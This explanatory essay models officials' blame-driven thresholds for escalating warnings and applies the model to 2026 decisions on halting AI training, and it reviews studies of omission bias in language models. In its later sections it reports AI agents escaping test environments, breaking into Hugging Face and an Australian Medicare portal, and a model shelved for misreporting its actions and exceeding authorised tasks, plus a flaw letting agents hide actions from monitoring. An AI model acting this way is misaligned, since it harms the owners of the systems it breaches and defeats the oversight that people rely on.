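Suppose an official expects blame a if she orders an evacuation and no flood comes, and blame b if she doesn't order one and a flood comes. Assume that nobody blames her when her decision turns out to be right. If the probability of a flood is p, her expected blame is (1 − p) × a for evacuating and p × b for not evacuating. If she cared only about avoiding blame, she would evacuate when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which happens when p is above a/(a + b).

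This blame threshold is an illustration. Nobody has measured a and b for real officials, and few officials care about nothing except blame.

The formula matches Taggart and Wilke's version of the action threshold, with blame in place of costs. If blame in the river town is proportional to the costs of the two errors, 10 and 390, then a is 1, b is 39 and the blame threshold is 1/40, or 2.5%. That is the same as the action threshold, so even a selfish official would make the right decision. The table shows what happens when blame changes.

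| What reviewers do | a | b | Blame threshold | Official A (5% risk) | Official B (1% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame in proportion to costs | 1 | 39 | 2.5% | Evacuates | Holds |
| Excuse omissions | 1 | 13 | 7.1% | Holds, wrongly | Holds |
| Stress duty and the severity of the loss | 1 | 117 | 0.85% | Evacuates | Evacuates, wrongly |
| Double both kinds of blame | 2 | 78 | 2.5% | Evacuates | Holds |

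In the second row, A expects blame of 0.95 if she evacuates and 0.65 if she holds, so omission bias leads her to leave the town in danger. In the third row, B expects 0.99 if he evacuates and 1.17 if he holds, so he orders an evacuation that the town doesn't need.

In the last row, hindsight makes reviewers twice as harsh about both errors. The officials have more to fear but make the same choices as before, because only the ratio of b to a affects the threshold. Hindsight bias distorts judgment more after an unlikely flood than after an expected dry night, so in practice it probably raises b more than a and pushes officials towards escalating.

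Treating missed warnings more harshly than false alarms is not necessarily a bias, because the right ratio of penalties depends on the hazard. In the previous section's invented example, an official who missed a warning was 50 times as likely to lose her job as one who raised a false alarm. If she cared only about her job, her threshold would be 1/51, or about 2%, which is close to the right threshold for the river town. But for a hazard with an action threshold of 20%, the right ratio would be 4 to 1, and a ratio of 50 to 1 would lead her to raise far too many alarms.

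Most officials presumably care about the town as well as themselves. If an official counts each unit of blame as w units of loss to the town, she evacuates when p is above (10 + wa)/(400 + wa + wb). With omission bias (a = 1 and b = 13) and w = 10, her threshold is 3.7%, so A would still evacuate at 5%. She would wrongly hold only if w were above about 33. A mild concern about blame therefore changes decisions only when the risk is near the proper threshold.

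*Socio-meteorology* (2021) shows a similar pattern in a simulation of flood warnings, with public trust in place of blame. When false alarms damage trust much more than missed floods do, forecasters do best with a relatively high warning threshold. The best threshold depends more on how each type of error affects trust as forecasts become more accurate.

### Whether voters reward precautions

Votes are one measure of how people judge officials. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning.

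When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

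A president may therefore win back some support after a disaster by sending money, which reduces the political damage from having failed to prevent it. This may not help a mayor who missed a warning, because voters may credit the money to Washington. People are also more likely to notice an evacuation order than the building of a levee. So the study is better evidence about credit for less visible, long-term precautions than about blame for emergency orders.

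In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters do value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also said how likely they would be to vote for a hypothetical governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention increased the governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief did.

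People may say this in a survey without voting that way, and the respondents were not a random sample of Americans. But Gilens and colleagues also found that voters approved 82% of the 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put on general election ballots, compared with 75% of legislatures' measures on all subjects.

Both studies could be right if voters value prevention but seldom hear about it. The survey told respondents exactly what the governor had done, whereas few real voters know who paid for a stronger levee. Healy and Malhotra found no sign that voters rewarded larger projects, which counts against this explanation because larger projects should be easier to notice. However, they had no measure of news coverage, and a large project can still get very little.

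An official responds to the blame and credit she expects, and she may be wrong about what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators mistakenly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A legislator with that belief will neglect prevention even if voters would have rewarded it.

### Precautions that look unnecessary because they worked

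Even voters who hear about a precaution may not be able to tell that it worked. If a town is evacuated and then floods, everyone can see that the order was justified. But if the mayor has volunteers raise the levee with sandbags and the town stays dry, residents see an expensive night's work and no flood, just as they would after a false alarm. They can't recognise the success unless they know that the river would have flooded the town without the sandbags. Healy and Malhotra suggest this is one reason voters don't reward preparedness.

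In the blame calculation, an official who takes a fully effective precaution always appears to have raised a false alarm. Her expected blame for acting is therefore a, the blame for a false alarm, whatever the risk. If b is the blame for failing to act before a flood, she acts only when the probability of a flood, p, is above a/b. With a at 1 and b at 39, this raises the threshold only from 2.5% to 2.56%, because most precautions against an unlikely flood really are unnecessary. The effect is much larger when the two errors draw similar blame. If both a and b were 1, the threshold would rise from 50% to 100%, and the official would never have a selfish reason to act.

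The mistake can also build up over time. If reviewers mistake ten successful precautions for false alarms, they may conclude that officials are too nervous and press them to wait longer. The next official would then face more blame for acting.

Reviewers can sometimes find out what would have happened without a precaution. If officials sandbagged a levee and the river peaked above the levee's old height, the sandbags probably saved the town. If the river peaked a metre below that height, the sandbags were unnecessary, though the decision to place them may still have been sound. Where no such measurement is available, reviewers can look for a similar place that took no precautions.

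The millennium bug shows why this comparison is needed. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting computers that might misread the new year's date. Very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the danger had been a hoax, while programmers replied that their work had prevented the failures, and the quiet New Year was consistent with both explanations. But countries that had done much less to prepare, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few serious problems, which suggests that at least part of the spending was unnecessary. The programmers' work may still have been useful, since countries differed in how much they relied on old computers.

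### What false alarms cost in trust

An official may also hold off because she fears that another false alarm would make people ignore later warnings. Unlike the fear of blame, this can be a legitimate reason to raise the threshold for acting, as in Roulston and Smith's model, but researchers disagree about how much false alarms reduce trust.

LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015) tested this with a game about icy roads. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes the set-up. In the game, 354 students managed a road company. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting made financial sense when the chance of freezing was above 20%. For many players, a computer program recommended salting when the chance of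 frost was high enough.

At its normal rate, the program recommended salting 45 times, and 29 of those recommendations (64%) were false alarms. A more cautious version recommended it 56 times, with 38 false alarms (68%). Players who received the extra false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions, though the effect was moderate. Very low false alarm rates also led to worse decisions, so simply warning less was not the best policy. Telling players the probability of frost improved their decisions and compliance more than reducing false alarms did.

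Evidence from real tornadoes is more alarming but harder to interpret. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households soon after 17 severe weather events in the United States. People were less likely to have taken protective action in counties where a larger share of past tornado warnings had been false. In the study's statistical model, raising that share by ten percentage points would reduce the odds of taking action by about 18%.

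But people did not seem to know how common false alarms were. Almost 65% of respondents rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most of the areas had been false. These ratings did not predict whether people took action. It is therefore unclear how false alarms would have changed their behaviour, and some other difference between the counties may explain the result. The response rate was only 11%, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution. They also review earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes, much of which found no such effect.

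Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, avoided the problem of faulty memories by counting casualties instead of asking people what they had done. They estimate that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. However, the study doesn't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

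Explaining a false alarm may limit the damage. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, says that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as before. It adds that repeated false alarms can be more harmful. In Carnation, a Washington state town below a dam, the sirens sounded falsely eight times in four years. Nautilus reports that the first alarm lasted more than 40 minutes and that the series left residents with lingering stress. A crew working on the system set off the first alarm by accident, so that alarm does not show how people react to an official's reasonable mistake.

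Losing trust in officials is also different from blaming them. A resident may start ignoring the sirens without wanting the mayor to resign, or may be furious with her and still obey the next evacuation order.

### Comparing blame for the two errors

An experiment could estimate b/a by giving people the same forecast, then having some read about a false alarm and others about a missed warning. No study described here does this for an emergency. McGraw and colleagues asked only about attacks that the government had failed to stop, and the research on trust is almost entirely about false alarms.

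The experiments in *Sharing conspiracy theories and staying in power* compared how people saw leaders who wrongly suspected another group of a conspiracy with how they saw leaders who overlooked a real one. When the groups were in conflict, leaders who raised false suspicions seemed more dominant and no less competent. When the groups were cooperating, these leaders could seem less competent. People always saw them as less warm.

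If emergencies resemble the situations in these experiments, people may forgive a false alarm more easily when they already feel threatened, such as in the months after a flood. But the experiments measured leaders' reputations rather than blame. A false accusation also insults the people accused, which a false flood warning does not do.

After Hurricane Irene in 2011, Peter McGraw told American public radio, in a report carried by WYSO, that officials who want to avoid blame can present the worst possible case. He said people are less outraged by exaggeration than by losing a house after someone told them it was safe to stay. This is an expert's opinion, but it is plausible, and it suggests that b is larger than a. We can't infer from it whether b is too large, since in the river town b should be 39 times a.

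### Evidence that people decide defensively

A defensive decision is one that a person makes to protect herself even though she thinks another option would be better for those she serves. Much of the evidence for such decisions comes from surveys. In 2019, Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer published a survey of 950 managers in a public administration. About 80% admitted that at least one of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive, and on average the managers described about a quarter of the ten as defensive. People may be reluctant to admit this, so the true share could be higher.

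Fear of blame can push people towards action or away from it. A doctor, for example, can expect blame for missing a tumour, but also for an operation that goes wrong. In a 2005 study, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 doctors in Pennsylvania in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. Some 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Many ordered tests or referred patients to specialists without a good medical reason, which resembles an official escalating too readily. But 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complicated problems.

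These doctors were in a dispute over the cost of malpractice insurance and had a reason to exaggerate. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber avoided this problem in a 2019 study by using treatment records from the American military. Active-duty patients treated at military hospitals could not sue for malpractice, while other patients could. Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that fear of lawsuits changes what doctors do, but by much less than one might expect from the 93%.

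A laboratory experiment shows how the change might work. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for signs of cancer, and some were falsely told that they were doing badly. Those people then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell images with cancer from clear ones hardly changed. They had mostly become more willing to report a cancer, much as an official might order an evacuation at a lower risk of flooding without having become better at predicting floods. They also searched for longer before deciding that an image was clear, so the criticism may have made them more careful.

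Officials sometimes escalate more cases after a public scandal. In November 2008, a London court convicted three people over the death of Peter Connelly, a toddler whom social workers had visited many times. Newspapers and politicians condemned the social workers, and the council dismissed its director of children's services. English councils asked courts to consider taking children into care in about 6,500 cases in the year to March 2009 and about 8,800 the following year.

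The rise in applications may have been an improvement, even though it looks like defensive escalation. If social workers had previously been too slow to act, the scandal may have moved them towards the right threshold. To find out, a reviewer would need to assess the risk to each child in the new cases, because the total number of applications doesn't show how many were warranted.

### Accountability for process and for outcomes

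McGraw and colleagues proposed fixed terms to protect officials from blame. Another approach is to keep officials accountable but judge them on how they decided. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability, in which people answer only for results.

In their 1999 research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, and if they don't know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and the reasoning behind the decision. People who know their audience's views tend to adopt them, and people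 who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

A mayor facing a flood often meets few of these conditions. She may know that voters are still angry about last year's needless evacuation. If she told reporters at noon that the town is safe, she also has a position to defend when the forecast worsens at six.

An experiment Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw published in 1992 is relevant to that second problem. Students invested a company's money in one of two products and then learned that it had done badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions put less additional money into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on the results. Process accountability might likewise make it easier for the mayor to reverse her noon announcement, although losing an imaginary company's money is much less serious than losing a town.

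Later research is more favourable to outcome accountability. In 2017, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported on a ten-month tournament in which more than a thousand people forecast world events. Some forecasters were held accountable for their accuracy, some for their reasoning, and some for both. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and their advantage grew over time. Those accountable for reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped others forecast.

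These results may differ because the tasks differed. A forecaster in a tournament answers many questions and soon learns the results, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out. A mayor may face only one serious flood warning in her career. It would make sense to score the weather service on hundreds of forecasts, and to judge the mayor on whether she obtained the forecast and considered and compared the costs. No study described here has tested this approach with emergency officials.

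Process accountability would stop luck from affecting how much blame officials expect. If reviewers penalised every official who didn't evacuate when the risk was above 2.5%, or who evacuated when it was below, whatever the river did, A would have no reason to fear a dry night and B would have no reason to order an evacuation to protect himself. But reviewers would have to examine quiet nights as well as disasters. Otherwise, an official who didn't evacuate at a 30% risk would usually escape a penalty.

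Officials could also learn to satisfy the reviewers without making better decisions. A mayor who wants to avoid an evacuation might press her forecaster to record the risk as 2% instead of 5%, so that the file supports her decision. To prevent this, the forecaster should send his estimate to the reviewers' archive when he sends it to her.

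## Which way the biases push decisions to escalate over AI

A mayor who hears a flood warning has a river gauge, records of past floods and the legal power to evacuate her town. A technology minister who hears a warning about AI may have nothing comparable. Suppose a company's newest model has broken out of the closed network where engineers were testing it, and some of them fear that a later version could permanently escape human control. The minister could convene other leaders, warn the public, order the company to withdraw the model from its customers, or order it to stop training new ones. If she is still reading briefings at the end of the month, she has by default not escalated.

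### How the decision differs from a flood

Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe against a record of outcomes, as a forecaster can check his 5% flood forecasts against what the river did on hundreds of nights, because no such catastrophe has occurred. People in powerful positions disagree about the risk. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, Paul Christiano, a new OpenAI board member, saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown.

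Suppose, with invented figures, that halting training for three months would do 10 units of harm and a catastrophe would do 10,000. If the halt would certainly prevent the catastrophe, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.1%. But the danger may return when training resumes, or a rival abroad may carry on training. If the halt removes only a twentieth of the expected harm, the threshold rises to 2%. If one adviser puts the risk at 0.01% and another at 5%, and the minister trusts them equally, her estimate is about 2.5% and she should order the halt. If she trusts the first adviser twice as much as the second, it is about 1.7% and she should not. Whether or not a catastrophe follows, a reviewer will be able to find an adviser who seems to have been right.

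Convening leaders costs far less than a halt, so a smaller risk can justify it, provided that the meeting does some good.

Less serious incidents are easier to count. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as web research with little supervision. A regulator could use these cases to estimate how often agents break into websites, but not how often a break-in leads to something far worse.

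The minister may also have no written trigger, such as the river town's six-metre mark, and no law that makes the decision hers. Even afterwards, people may disagree about whether the feared event happened. Everyone can see that a town has flooded, but if an AI agent reads internal files on a government server and does no obvious damage, some people will see a software fault and others the first stage of a disaster.

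### Why the biases might favour holding

None of the experiments on blame described so far concerned AI, so any view of how the biases affect decisions to escalate over AI is inferred from other hazards.

The argument that the biases favour holding off begins with the harms of a halt, which are certain and easy to see. Customers lose a product, investors lose money, and both can complain immediately. If the halt works, the catastrophe doesn't happen, and it is hard to show that it would have. A town can compare the river's peak with the height of its levee to learn whether sandbags saved it, but there is no similar way to measure how close a model came to escaping control. A minister who prevents a catastrophe may therefore get the same blame as one who overreacted.

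If she instead holds and a catastrophe follows, she can share the blame with the company that built the model and the other governments that heard the same warnings. This protects her only partly, because people tend to blame the senior person even when a subordinate made the decision.

A catastrophe could also be so severe that nobody remains to blame the official. Suppose she expects blame of 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a missed catastrophe, which gives a blame threshold of 1%. If half of the possible catastrophes would leave no survivors, or no public life in which to hold an inquiry, the expected blame for a miss falls to 49.5 and her threshold rises to about 2%. If all of them would, protecting her reputation never gives her a reason to escalate. Fear of blame is then weakest for the worst outcomes, but she would still have a selfish reason to act because she would presumably die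 too.

Omission bias may discourage a halt less than one might expect. Many of the students who rejected a vaccine disliked the thought of killing a child who would otherwise have lived. The losses from a halt are mainly money and time. A halt could delay a medicine, but few reviewers would say that the minister had killed the patients who died of their disease without it. The visible losses and the lack of credit for success are probably better reasons to expect her to hold back.

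### Why they might favour escalating

If a catastrophe leaves survivors, they may judge the minister by how severe it was. In the studies of imagined terrorist attacks, blame closely tracked the severity of the attack but hardly changed with its likelihood. Explaining that the risk had been only 0.5% might therefore not reduce the blame a minister receives.

Earlier warnings would also look decisive. Even a surprising disaster can seem foreseeable once investigators have explained it, and AI companies keep records that make explanations easy to find. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI found one break-in by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". In a record that large, an inquiry would almost always find something that looked like a warning.

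According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If there were 20,000 and a catastrophe followed one of them, the file on that incident would look damning in hindsight. But a minister who ordered a halt after every similar incident would have ordered 20,000 halts. A fair reviewer would have to ask what set that incident apart from the others at the time.

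Lawyers are already using recorded warnings in this way, without waiting for a catastrophe. In September 2026, James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. His motion quotes Christiano, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and its chief executive Sam Altman, according to Tom's Hardware. Altman had told the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" unless it can make "an extremely strong case" that humans can keep control of them. A minister who reads the motion can easily imagine a lawyer using the warnings in her own inbox against her.

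But fear of such a review may not lead the minister to order a halt, because convening leaders or issuing a public warning also puts on record that she took the danger seriously, much as an unnecessary test can protect a doctor. She could end up calling too many meetings and ordering too few halts.

### Why the direction might vary

A third view is that the biases have no fixed direction, because blame for inaction depends on duties, recorded warnings and earlier failures. If the law makes the minister responsible for deciding whether a model is safe, people will be less forgiving if she doesn't act. A break-in last month gives her a reason to act, just as a heavy defeat gave the football coaches one. If an earlier halt seemed pointless, people may expect her to leave the company alone.

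The effect of omission bias also depends on the default. When companies can train models freely, ordering a halt is the act an official has to defend. If companies need approval first, as Uthmeier wanted, approving a model becomes that act, and an official who fears blame has a reason to withhold approval. Omission bias would then favour keeping the halt in place.

The weakness of this view is that somebody can always find a condition to explain a result afterwards, so its predictions need to be made in advance. One prediction is that officials with no assigned duty who have seen no serious incident will rarely order an expensive halt. Another is that after a well-documented incident, people will criticise delay more than caution, even if the harm was small. The events of 2026 provide more evidence on the second prediction than the first.

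### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI first stopped developing its models after the news in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It stopped again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI announced this second pause a few hours after disclosing that its agents had also acted unexpectedly on federal government websites.

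Much of the pressure on OpenAI was to do more. Condon reports that lawmakers and technical experts wanted AI companies to slow down. Uthmeier filed his motion three days after OpenAI announced the pause because he wanted an independent party, not just the company, to decide when it was safe to continue. Trump refused to slow the industry, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". He wasn't blaming OpenAI for its pause, but a minister who ordered a halt could expect to hear the same argument.

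OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports the company's account that during the halt it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and that they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. So a halt can sometimes produce evidence that it was worthwhile. OpenAI could point to specific flaws it had fixed, although nobody can show that a model would have used them to do serious damage.

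Those discoveries make the pause look wise, but OpenAI did not know about the flaws when it stopped. It knew that a model had reached the internet from an environment designed to prevent this, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. That was a good reason to stop and investigate, and it would have been just as good if the agents had found nothing.

It is harder to judge whether 11 days was long enough. In late October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times. A reviewer would want some independent evidence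 about the fixes, because OpenAI wished to resume.

At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), it did so because in some internal tests the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done, and because it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, spoke of "a trade-off" and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

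Rai quotes nobody who blamed OpenAI for being too cautious. That fits the prediction that caution is easier to defend after recent incidents. But the public had never used the model, so few people could say what they had lost. An official who withdrew a model that millions relied on would probably get a much angrier reaction.

### The late warning to Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In November, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age used them to compile a timeline.

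| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
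| 15 September | Staff confirm that the vulnerability exists |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies learn of the incident |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public in late September that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government of the breach and had done so in an unacceptable way, according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. He also said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay between discovering the breach and notifying the government to "validating and investigating the facts".

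The criticism of the delay depends very little on the outcome. The portal held aggregate statistics, the government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister called what it had accessed "not particularly sensitive". A reviewer who judged only by results would have treated the break-in as a near miss and not pursued it further.

Criticism of the delay does not depend much on hindsight either. By 12 August, OpenAI had a written record of the break-in, and it waited another 29 days to send an email. Suppose that an early warning takes 1 unit of staff time, and that a criminal who found an open hole in a government server could do harm equivalent to 1,000 units. The warning is then worth sending if the chance of a criminal finding the hole is above 0.1%. OpenAI could have said in the email that it was still checking the details. The eight weeks before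 12 August are different, because the company may not have known about the break-in for most of that time. To blame it for those weeks, a reviewer would have to show that it should have been watching its agents more closely.

Albanese's own government had also been slow, so he was not a neutral judge. Its agencies had missed the break-in for almost three months, and its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the incident before they were ready. The public heard about it roughly two weeks after OpenAI's email. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials had not been confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing that week, which is much the same defence OpenAI gave for its own delay.

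A reviewer should hold both to the same standard, though OpenAI had a stronger duty to report the breach because its agent had caused it. Some of the anger about the late email may have been about the break-in itself, so this case is imperfect evidence that people blame omissions. The AP reported that the inquiry would also examine why Australia's security agencies had failed to detect the breach.

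### Who drew the blame

OpenAI also faced criticism for not acting on a warning about one of its users. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) cites a report that the company had flagged the account of a person later accused of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but had not told the police. After the shooting, Canadian regulators called for changes and the company agreed to new policies.

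Whether this criticism was fair depends partly on how many similar accounts the company had flagged that led to no violence. But even a weak warning might have been worth passing on, because a report does far less harm than a death.

Uthmeier is the nearest example of an official who tried to escalate. He argued in his motion that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He publicised the motion in a video, which suggests he expected credit for it. Blaze Media's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) praised him for not waiting for the companies to act, but admitted that Floridians could lose a valuable source of knowledge. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company wanted rules for the entire industry and "not just one company". But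 Uthmeier had only asked a judge for a halt, so nobody had yet lost anything because of him.

In these cases, the recorded blame fell mostly on delay and very little on caution. This supports the prediction about well-documented incidents and is consistent with biases that favour escalating. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because journalists are more likely to report a break-in than a week in which an official read a warning and rightly did nothing.

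Most of the decisions were also made by a company. OpenAI bore much of the cost of its own pauses, and it may have hoped to avoid regulation by acting first. A minister who orders a halt imposes the cost on someone else, who can sue her or campaign against her. None of these cases includes an official who ordered a halt and then had to answer for its cost, so they do not test the main argument that the biases favour holding. The evidence so far best fits the view that the direction varies. The incidents of 2026 have probably made people less tolerant of delay in cheap steps such as notifying a government, but it is unclear whether they would blame an official more for ordering an expensive halt that proved unnecessary or for failing to order one that was needed.

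### When officials ask a language model

An official unsure what to do might consult a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the model may have an omission bias of its own. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models' answers with people's.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four studies. In the first, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 situations. Nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices. In the dilemmas, the models' answers favoured inaction more strongly than people's did, whether or not acting would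 have broken a moral rule.

The second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas without changing their logic. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", but people did not. So such a model may answer "no" both when a minister asks whether to halt a training run and when she asks whether to let it continue. The third study found both biases again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version its developers had fine-tuned, or trained further, to work as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without this training showed neither, and nor did one that researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Training a model to give answers that people approve of may therefore have made it less likely to recommend action.

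Results like these can depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that just relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments do not hold up. This criticism is less damaging to Cheung and colleagues, who varied the wording themselves and reported its effect as a finding. But nobody should treat the size of a model's omission bias as fixed. Sensitivity to wording is itself a problem for an official, because she also has to choose how to word her question.

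A newer test, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), covers more models and uses 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions with opposite defaults. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering in the road. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver tells him to. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver stops him. The model is asked whether the driver should tell the friend to act in the first version, and whether the driver should stop him in the second. If it answers "no" to both, the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second. Lee and colleagues count this inconsistency as omission bias, and answering "yes" to both as action bias.

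The eight models in the main test showed omission bias at rates from 6% for Gemini-2.0-Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. The rate was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Grok 4.3. Lee and colleagues also compared model sizes within three families, and the larger model showed less omission bias in each.

These rates overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which moral theories disagree, and the average rate for the eight models was 30% on these but about 17% on a random selection. Inaction was also always the "no" answer, so the test cannot separate a preference for inaction from the preference for "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. The only OpenAI models tested were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which were several generations old by late 2026, and a minister would probably consult a newer model.

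Lee and colleagues also tried four instructions that might reduce the bias. The table gives averages for the eight models.

| Instruction to the model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step first | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle first | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Give a tentative answer, then argue against it | 40% | 5% | 54% |
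| Give a tentative answer, then imagine the default reversed | 57% | 1% | 42% |

The two instructions that failed resemble remedies for bias in people. Giving reasons for other diagnoses reduced hindsight bias in the 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues, and imagining the default reversed was suggested earlier as a check for reviewers with omission bias. Lee and colleagues think these instructions may have backfired because the models gave a tentative answer first and then found reasons for it. People also defend positions they have already taken, so a human reviewer might judge better by writing out the reversed case before reaching a verdict, though nobody has tested this.

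The instructions that worked also made the models more likely to recommend action in both versions. Gemini-2.0-Flash, which had the least omission bias when it answered directly, had the most action bias, at 23%. An adviser who always recommended a halt would show no omission bias but would be a terrible adviser. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests judging a model's bias partly by how well it works in practice, since people's mental shortcuts often serve them well.

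It is unclear how far such advice would influence officials. Maximilian Maier told Dolan that his team had not studied how people respond to it. *A moral Turing test* reports that participants often struggled to tell a model's moral justifications from a person's, and agreed more with those they believed a person had written. A model's reasoning might therefore sway a minister more easily if it reached her in a memo under an aide's name.

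If the official wants an AI model's opinion, an aide could present the case to it in two separate conversations, once with training continuing unless she stops it and once with training halted unless she lets it resume. If the answer both times is to leave things as they are, it doesn't help her decide whether to halt training.
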